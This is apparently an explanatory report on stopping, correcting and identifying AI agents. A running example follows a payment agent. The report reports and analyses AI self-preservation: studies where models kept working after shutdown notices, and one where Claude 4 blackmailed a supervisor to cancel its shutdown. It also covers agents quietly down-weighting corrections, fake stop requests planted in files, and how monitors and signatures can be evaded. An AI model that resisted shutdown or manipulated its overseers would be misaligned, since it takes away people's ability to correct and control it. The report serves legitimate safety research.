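| Site | Who usually controls it | What can survive a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
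| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Copies of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and the tool calls it has made |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Effects on outside systems; built-in controls are still mostly proposals |
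| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems, though the records may be lost |

The list is not exhaustive. Perez adds that the July incident revealed another site, the shared software store through which the agents exchanged messages.

Sub-agents make partial stops more likely. Suppose the payment agent has started three sub-agents to check new suppliers, and one of them has started a fourth on another company's servers. Ending the payment agent's program leaves all four running unless the system has been set up to stop them too. The scaffold can keep a register of sub-agents and pass the stop on to each, but the register will miss any that an agent started without going through the scaffold. Deriving each sub-agent's credentials from its parent's is safer, because cancelling the parent's access then cancels the sub-agent's too, though only for services that recognise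 the link. The firm should also wait for each part to confirm that it has stopped, and treat a missing confirmation as a failure.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Suppose the stop arrives just after the agent has submitted a €3,000 transfer and before the bank has replied. If the clerk sends it again, she may pay twice, and if she does nothing, the supplier may go unpaid. Programmers handle this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same reference. Without one, the clerk has to ask the bank whether the transfer went through before deciding whether to resend it.

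Some jobs have several steps that the agent cannot group into one transaction, so it may have paid for a delivery but not yet booked the lorry. Before the agent starts, the deployer should decide whether whoever finds a half-done job should complete it or reverse it. The payment agent has reached a safe state when the firm knows the outcome of every transfer and has dealt with every scheduled action, and no part of the agent can still spend money.

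Even then, stopping can cause harm because other people depend on the agent's work. If the firm stops its agent on payday, the staff still need their wages. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and the water supply takes days to recover. He argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to provide a minimum service without the AI system, at least enough to treat urgent patients or authorise payments.

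Investigators will need the activity log, the agent's memory, its instructions, the versions of the model and scaffold, and a list of the credentials it used. A category 0 stop can destroy anything held only in the computer's working memory. Operators can stop the agent quickly and still preserve evidence if they continuously copy the records to a place it cannot reach. These copies also guard against altered records, such as the false tool results that METR found in the July transcripts.

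Restarting an agent requires separate conditions. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, its agents were back on the internet a day later. Before restarting an agent, a firm should at least know how the failure happened, test the repair against the route the agent took and likely alternatives, replace any exposed credentials, and name the person who may approve the restart. It can then restart the agent in stages with tighter limits.

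Perez describes a staged return of this kind on a much larger scale. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to stop that method by detecting and blocking particular requests. Access returned in stages over the following weeks.

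### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a stop mechanism is useful only if people have also decided how to use it. He asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator is easy to stop because anyone may press its red button, the danger is visible, and nobody needs special knowledge. Even so, when an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man in February 2026, people passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. These incidents show that installing a button is not enough, although two cases cannot prove that the campaign worked.

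For the payment agent, the people who could spot a problem may lack the power to act. A bookkeeper might notice an odd payee but have no access to the agent's controls, while the IT administrator can cancel the credential but knows nothing about the suppliers. California addressed a similar problem in oil refineries after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery. It required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The firm using the payment agent could let any employee pause it and give named people the authority to stop it fully, redirect it or restart it. Whether a public authority can order a stop is a separate legal question.

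The evidence needed to pause or stop an agent should depend on how much harm a mistaken decision would do. A ten-minute pause on a quiet afternoon disrupts little, so one strange payment might justify it. A full stop on payday might need more evidence. Some problems appear only in a pattern, such as five new payees in a week, so the firm has to decide in advance which patterns matter. It also needs a way for outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July, to report problems.

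### What 1,213 incidents reveal

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his method and analysed the other 1,400. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify each incident from its reports by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. He settled disagreements between the models using fixed rules and his own judgment, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

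Nothing stopped the system in 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, so this figure includes harms that were over too quickly for anyone to intervene, such as a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the other 241 incidents. Government agencies stopped the system in 58, courts in 41, infrastructure providers in 34 and built-in technical cut-offs in only 32.

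Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, and possible but not in place in the other 632. In 506 of those 632, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make others do so. In the other 126, someone would have had to build the technology.

Stops were more common with agentic systems, occurring in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist human decisions and 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez does not claim to know why. One possible reason is that a robotaxi has an identifiable operator and a permit that an agency can suspend, while a deepfake may have neither. When a stop was possible but did not occur, the missing element was legal in 87% of the non-agentic cases but technical in 30 of the 35 agentic ones.

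That last figure leaves out cases where people could have stopped the agent but didn't, so it doesn't show that agents mostly need better off-switches. Perez's numbers imply that 82 of the 120 agentic incidents went unstopped. If 35 of them lacked a means of stopping, the other 47 had one that nobody used. For those systems, better triggers and clearer authority might have helped more than new technology. The evidence about software agents is thin, since they accounted for only six of the 30 technical gaps, while vehicles and robots accounted for 23. Perez found just two incidents in the whole collection that involved resistance to being stopped.

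Perez's finding that most gaps were legal depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content. One of his rules treated these harms as legal gaps because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. This rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal cases. Moving those cases to the technical group would cut the legal share from 80% to about 41%. Perez's own check moves only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, which lowers the share to 68%.

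The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen largely because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five. The finding that most incidents went unstopped is more reliable, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically went unstopped. However, the database relies on public reports, which favour visible harms. If someone pauses an agent before it does any damage, journalists are unlikely to report it, so the 80% of incidents that went unstopped is not an estimate of how often attempts to stop AI systems fail.

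### Who holds the controls?

A fully controllable agent obeys whoever holds the controls. That could be a thief with a stolen administrator password, or a finance director who wants to hide payments to himself. A human clerk might refuse to make those payments or might report them to an auditor, but a perfectly obedient agent would do neither. Technical definitions of controllability don't settle who should hold the controls. ISO/IEC deliberately leave that open, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that deciding who may interrupt or override an agent is a governance problem.

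The firm can reduce the danger by dividing the powers. It can let many people pause the agent but require two people to raise its spending limit or add a payee, and it can keep the records where none of them can edit them. This works if a wrongful pause does less damage than a wrongful payment, which is usually but not always true. A rival could do real harm by halting the firm's payments on payday, and each additional person with access gives an impostor another identity to steal, so stop commands need authentication too.

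Developers could also train the agent to refuse some orders. This need not conflict with controllability, because an agent that declines to make a fraudulent transfer leaves the money where it is, and the agent's owners can still switch it off. The conflict begins when an agent acts to prevent people from stopping or correcting it. An agent that resists a director it believes is corrupt might be right, but the same disposition would lead it to resist correction when it had wrongly judged the director to be corrupt.

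Sometimes the people who can stop a system disagree about whether they should. When the US government issued its directive in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The models still went offline for everyone because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

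## Will an agent accept being stopped?

Cancelling a bank credential stops payments whether or not the agent cooperates, but a pause, a wind-down or a new instruction works well only if the agent complies.

An agent that obeys a shutdown command may still resist being stopped, for example by having talked its operator out of giving the command earlier. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) therefore sets three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition excludes agents that would meet the first two by doing nothing.

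Researchers call an agent that cooperates with correction "corrigible". Nate Soares and colleagues, who formalised the idea in 2015, also wanted the agent to avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's version of the reasoning: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the payment agent has paid 20 of 40 invoices and measures its success only by the number paid. Continuing could bring the count to 40, so the agent has a reason not to stop, even if it isn't conscious or afraid. An agent that translates novels or searches for new drugs would have the same reason, because staying on helps with nearly every goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

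*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out gaps in the argument. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another. If the payment agent also gives weight to the finance director's wishes, her order to stop counts against continuing, and whether it stops depends on how it balances her wishes against its task. Thorstad mainly asks whether agents would resist being stopped on the way to a catastrophe. That conclusion needs even stronger assumptions, since a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. The coffee argument is most convincing for a single-minded agent, and it does not establish how single-minded real agents are.

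### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has an incentive to leave its off-switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what she values. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

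Suppose the payment agent is considering an unusual invoice, which has a 0.8 probability of being genuine and a 0.2 probability of being forged. Paying it is worth +10 to the firm if it is genuine and −20 if it is forged.

- Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfectly informed human yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the payment only if the invoice is genuine.

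The agent therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the agent information about what she wants.

If the supervisor errs with probability *e*, she blocks some genuine invoices and lets some forged ones through, so deferring to her yields an average of 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. Deferring beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. At an error rate of 40%, deferring yields 3.2, and an agent that maximizes only the expected payoff does better by bypassing her.

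That threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of forgery at 2% instead of 20%, acting yields 9.4 and deferring yields 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so the agent defers only if she errs less than about 4% of the time. An agent that is certain the invoice is genuine expects to gain nothing by asking, and to lose if there is any chance that she will wrongly refuse, even when its certainty is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, with imperfectly rational humans, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the agent will do for any belief and any pattern of human error.

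Assuming a fixed error rate probably underrates the supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a supervisor who errs mainly when little is at stake. If she blocks 12% of genuine invoices but lets through only 2% of forged ones, deferring yields 6.96, nearly as much as with a perfect supervisor.

Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less sure of itself, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and strengthening its incentive to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Deferring is also sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

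The game's most demanding assumption is that the robot already aims at the human's benefit. Thornley thinks it is hard to build agents that always do what people want, and an agent with some other goal would have no reason to treat a stop as useful information. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If the payment agent could check the invoice another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

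### Learning without learning to avoid the switch

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions during training, even if nobody intended it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. These rewards average 0.5 for outdoor work, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

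Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns, so that it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task, and ask which learning methods are unaffected by it.

Q-learning does not teach the robot to avoid being stopped. It values going outside by the best next action, which is carrying a box, even when someone forced the robot to do something else. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the robot really took, so it averages in the forced shutdowns and learns to avoid the rain. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa use, after an interruption, an action that the robot would have chosen for itself. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, too demanding for any computer to run, can learn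 to behave well in every deterministic computable environment and still be safely interruptible.

These proofs hold only in the long run and under certain conditions. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the environment must be finite, the agent must keep exploring all of it, and interruptions must leave it enough opportunity to do so. The result may not carry over to language models, which developers usually train by adjusting the model's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods, known as policy search, are easy to make safely interruptible. Their theorems also do not cover stops the agent knows about in advance, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m., for which people would want it to prepare.

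### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley starts with an agent that is already trained, understands that people could shut it down and is able to interfere. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does not qualify, since it has neither the knowledge nor the means. An agent in his model can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it. He proves three theorems:

- An agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
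- An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Suppose someone will press the shutdown button with a probability of 30% if the agent leaves it alone and 10% if the agent interferes. The agent values running at 10 and being shut down at 2. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and interfering has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1.6 in value to interfere. If it gave results at the next step half as much weight, it would give up at most 0.8.

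The theorems do not require the agent to calculate expected values like this. For the result about preferences and actions, Thornley assumes roughly that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, that it prefers better chances of better outcomes, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. He also assumes that it cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, designers must make the agent violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. In a first look through the conditions, Thornley finds none that would clearly be both feasible and helpful to violate.

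Thorstad disputes the assumption about tampering. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the order changes what the dog prefers. He argues that an order to stop is likewise evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so an agent with some respect for human wishes would not be indifferent between defying the order and following it. Thornley argues that training agents to be averse to tampering would be difficult. Thorstad replies that this training is needed only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore people even when they warn it emphatically, which nobody has proved. They disagree mostly about which dispositions training gives an agent, and decision theory cannot settle that.

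A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) rests on a bolder assumption, that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards consistent with what it saw in training. In a new situation where shutdown is one of many options, most such sets give a higher reward to another option. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because people and current models both carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a person who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. Thorstad does accept that more experience of shutdown requests during training could improve safety.

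Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) are trying to build agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, which would remove a motive for prolonging their own operation. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where a button changes the length of the game. The agents learned to choose randomly among lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that choosing randomly can mean collecting far fewer coins. If a short run offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent would choose the long run and collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one.

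### Ranking the stop command first

Another proposal is to rank stop commands above every other objective. If obedience is worth 100 in a weighted total, a job worth 150 outweighs it. Under a strict ranking, the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the job only to break ties, so no job is valuable enough to justify ignoring a stop. Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean, because no quantity of the lower-ranked good adds up to any of the higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies them to a version of the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown instruction as a separate part of each option and requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other.

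A strict ranking can have strange effects when outcomes are uncertain. The payment agent would check its messages all day and pay no invoices if that cut its chance of missing a stop from one in a million to one in two million. Designers would need to treat very small differences as ties. They would also have to decide exactly what to rank first, because an agent that scores points for obeying stops has a reason to provoke them, and penalties for disobeying give it a reason to keep the message from arriving.

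*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) called corrigibility an open problem. Perez, whose project reviewed about 130 sources, found in 2026 that engineers had made real progress on resistance but still had no robust solution. Nobody can write a ranking directly into today's language models. Developers have to rely on training and instructions, so the practical evidence comes from tests.

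### Models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad, who calls this the most comprehensive study of its kind, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

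Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's resistance to 67%. It fell to 2% when the prompt strictly ranked the shutdown instruction above "literally any other instruction".

In a 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown. Thorstad takes this as a sign that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations.

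### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The maths experiment has a much more mundane explanation than self-preservation. The models had instructions to finish a job, but none saying that the shutdown mattered more. A conscientious employee might also work through a fire drill that looked like a glitch in the alarm.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) tested this explanation by making the instructions clearer. When they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. That result counts against the self-preservation account, since this reason would have given a model trying to protect itself more cause to resist.

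Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task, which involved no significant harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiment, but they are less reassuring to someone deploying an agent. Grok 4 kept going two times out of three after an instruction that most people would consider clear. An operator in a hurry may write a less clear one, and the firm loses the same amount of money whether its agent misunderstood the instruction or resisted it.

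### What developers ask for, and how newer models respond

The two developers whose models feature most in these experiments have written that they want models to accept correction. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids its models from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

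In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven 2026 models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of agents partway through a job and observing what the model did next. They drew 50 jobs from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between real developers and coding agents). They worded the request in six ways, from a plain "Stop now, please" to a warning about an exhausted budget, and tried each wording at ten positions in each job, for a total of 63,000 tests. In each test, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

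Models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of the tests on each, which is broadly what their developers ask for. Most models did much worse in earlier runs without the signature system. Biyani and colleagues also tested whether agents would wrongly stop when they read fake stop requests hidden in files and query results. The agents again had no way to check the requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

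| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When agents can't verify who sent a stop request, those that obey their operator more reliably also tend to be easier to trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped for its operator but also stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, so anyone who could slip it a file could probably halt its work. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes but also 23% of the genuine requests. When it could verify who was asking, it stopped for every genuine request. The signature system seems to help a great deal, but it both named a trusted operator and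 provided a way to verify requests, and the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Models did not always comply after verifying a request. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures made up a little under 1% of all SWE-chat tests. In one example, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its repair was finished but not yet submitted. Some failures look more like clerical errors. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that Biyani and colleagues classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply that meant "postpone".

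The reasons models gave mostly concerned the job or the request. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failures involved a suspicion that the request was not genuine. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the check. Putting the task first accounted for 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the collection. Kimi even treated the warning about its budget as a reason to finish the repair quickly. Another AI model sorted these explanations, and Biyani and colleagues do not claim that the explanations reveal the real motive.

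In the runs without a check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent carried on with the job without refusing or asking for a delay. Operators who watch only for refusals would miss these failures, so they also have to watch what the agent does after the request to stop.

These low rates do not show that models have become more obedient since Schlatter's experiment, because the two tests differ too much. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the reply to one request, blocked the commands models proposed, and gave the models no chance to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would get a perfect score. The jobs all involved software. All the goals came from the instructions, so the tests do not cover goals a model might have picked up in training.

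Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The averages were about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, stopped every time on SWE-chat. Test recognition is therefore a somewhat less plausible explanation for their good results, though the models under test may detect signs that the judges miss.

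### Staying correctable

A test of this kind shows how an agent behaves on the day it is tested. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that such a test is not enough for agents that can change how they learn. The paper calls an agent teachable if people can still correct it after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make to itself.

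If an agent learns from both task rewards and people's corrections, and can adjust how much weight each receives, it may gradually reduce the weight of corrections towards zero when they tend to lower its score. Nobody would see it refuse a correction. It would still perform well and appear to update, but the same correction would change its behaviour less than it did a month earlier. Wang and colleagues support this mechanism with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have observed it in deployed systems. They propose testing for it by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections at intervals and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

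## What should be visible about an agent, and to whom?

People could not tell from an agent's results alone that it was becoming harder to correct. The other information they need depends on who they are. Transparency can show them five things about an agent.

| What transparency reveals | Who needs it most | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That an agent is acting | Affected third parties, such as a supplier who gets an email from the payment agent | Decide whether to rely on the message or ask for a person |
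| On whose authority it acts | Affected third parties and regulators | Find out whom to contact and who must answer for the result |
| What permissions it has | Deployers and users | Remove access that the job does not need |
| What it did | Users, deployers and auditors | Correct mistakes and reconstruct incidents |
| How its developers built and tested it | Deployers, auditors and regulators | Judge whether it suits the job |

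Someone who knows one of these things may not know the others. The supplier may know that an AI agent wrote the email but not whether the firm or a fraudster runs it. An auditor may have a complete record of a payment without knowing whether anyone tested the agent on forged invoices. Some information should also be kept from outsiders. A forger who knew that the agent pays any invoice up to €5,000 without approval could keep fake invoices within that limit.

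### Transparency, explainability and legibility

Transparency concerns access to information. Explainability is how accurately people can explain why a system produced a particular output, and legibility is how well the intended reader can understand the information. Suppose the payment agent's log runs to 40,000 lines of machine-readable text. The firm can find out what the agent did, but its bookkeeper can't read the log, and an engineer who can read it may still be unable to explain why the model chose one account number over another. A summary that reads "All invoices paid as usual" is legible but could be false.

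Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts. They argue that logs and explanations create accountability only if they match what the system did, suit the people who will read them, and reach someone with the duty and power to intervene. An agent's own written reasoning may not be a reliable explanation of what it did.

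### Identifying an agent

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess three ways to get information about agents in use: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They present these as options for further study and do not call for immediate adoption.

An agent identifier shows others that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. The deployer attaches it to some of the agent's outputs, for example as a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to a website. The deployer has to decide which outputs need an identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent.

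An identifier can also link to an agent card, which might list test results, past incidents, tools, permissions, goals and the companies behind the agent. A full card could expose trade secrets, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model. One remedy is selective disclosure. For example, a bank might learn that an auditor found nothing in the instructions designed to defeat the model's safeguards, but it would have to trust the auditor because it couldn't see the instructions itself.

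*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The same agent can behave differently in two sessions, for instance if in one it has read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The proposed ID is modeled on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

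Suppose an agent malfunctions while its user isn't paying attention, and begins spamming discussion forums and overloading other websites. Each site can already cancel the agent's access token, but the agent can still move to another site. With a shared ID, all the sites could report the same instance to its deployer, which could investigate and shut it down, though this works only if the deployer responds.

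The recipient of an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that its claimed author issued it, that it belongs to this agent and not to an impostor with a copy, and that the author is trustworthy. Cryptography can help with the first three but not the last. Even a genuine ID can lead to outdated information. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's system card. The paper also warns that people who rely too heavily on forgeable IDs could accuse an innocent user, who may not know how to challenge the evidence.

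### How a website checks a signed request

Digital signatures make an identifier much harder to forge. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 9421, describes how to sign selected parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a working draft that may still change, adapts the standard to agents and other automated visitors.

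The method uses a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can check them but not create them. If the payment agent also orders paper from a supplier's website, the check works as follows:

1. The agent's provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent prepares its order and lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These must include the name of the supplier's site, or the full address of the page, and the address of the provider's directory.
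3. The agent adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a short code that identifies the key, and a tag for this kind of signature. It arranges all of this in a fixed format, called the signature base, and signs it with the private key.
4. The agent sends the order with three extra lines, which contain the signature, the list of what it covers and the directory's address.
5. The supplier's site fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the public key that matches the code.
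6. The site builds its own signature base from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if any covered part has changed in substance or the signature has expired.

The site has to rebuild the signature base because software between the two sides may legitimately reorder or reformat parts of the message. If the site can't reach the directory and doesn't have the key, it should treat the request as unverified rather than forged.

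A successful check proves that someone holding a key from that directory signed the covered parts. Meunier and Major emphasise that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the order. The check identifies the directory, not an individual session. A provider that wants sites to tell two of its agents apart should give them separate keys and directories. An instance ID would have to be included as extra signed information.

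A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The draft's sample signature covers only the site's name and the directory's address, and it is valid for 11,111 seconds (about three hours). Anyone who captured it during that time could attach it to a different order on the same site. Signing the page address and a digest of the order (a short code computed from its contents) ties the signature to that order. Someone could still submit the same order twice unless the site requires a number that works only once.

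Stolen keys are a bigger problem because the draft has no method for revoking them. The provider can remove a stolen key from its directory, but sites keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

The scheme also helps only with agents whose providers want sites to recognise them. Most web requests carry no signature, so a site can't learn anything about a sender from a missing one. In July 2026, Hugging Face would have known whom to call if the requests had carried a signature from OpenAI, but agents using stolen credentials and unauthorised routes to the internet had no reason to sign anything.

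A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a standard card on which a provider can publish an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A site could then notice an agent that sends far more requests than its provider declared. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) classes such tools as agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that influence how they interact with the world. Its three functions are to attribute actions and information to agents, users and others; to shape agents' interactions; and to detect and remedy harm. Signatures mainly serve attribution, so a supplier that accepts a forged order still needs a way to cancel it and recover its costs.

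### Monitoring an agent as it works

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags, blocks or pauses anything suspicious. The deployer can monitor everything that enters and leaves the model, while a bank that receives the agent's requests can monitor only those requests. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to store the activity. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping a record of the chat.

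By early 2024, some cloud providers were offering certain business customers language models without stored logs, as long as the provider could monitor for abuse in real time. This appeals to companies that want to protect trade secrets. Google's version of "no logging" still kept logs for 72 hours.

Monitoring works best for rules that software can check immediately, such as spending limits or bans on using certain tools or leaking account numbers. It can also combine information about many agents. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank's systems.

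However, a real-time monitor misses harm that becomes visible only later. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, then decides whom to hire. A bias against some group might be apparent only across many decisions at many companies. If the monitor kept no records, nobody could go back and look for the bias.

### One entry in an activity log

Activity logs let people review what an agent has done. Deployers and outside services can each keep one. The firm's log shows a transfer among the agent's other actions, while the bank's log shows what happened to the money. The invented example below shows what the payment agent's scaffold might record when the agent pays an invoice.

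| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Entry | 4,172 |
| Time | 9 October 2026, 14:03:22 |
| Agent instance | payments-7f3c, with model and scaffold versions |
| Request | R-2207, from employee account 118: "Pay the invoices due this week" |
| Action | Submit transfer of €4,800 for invoice 5518 |
| Payee account | Ending 3391, supplied by sub-agent check-02b9 (entry 4,168) |
| Permission used | Bank credential C-14, limit €5,000 per transfer |
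| Approval | Not required |
| State before | Balance €61,250; invoice 5518 unpaid |
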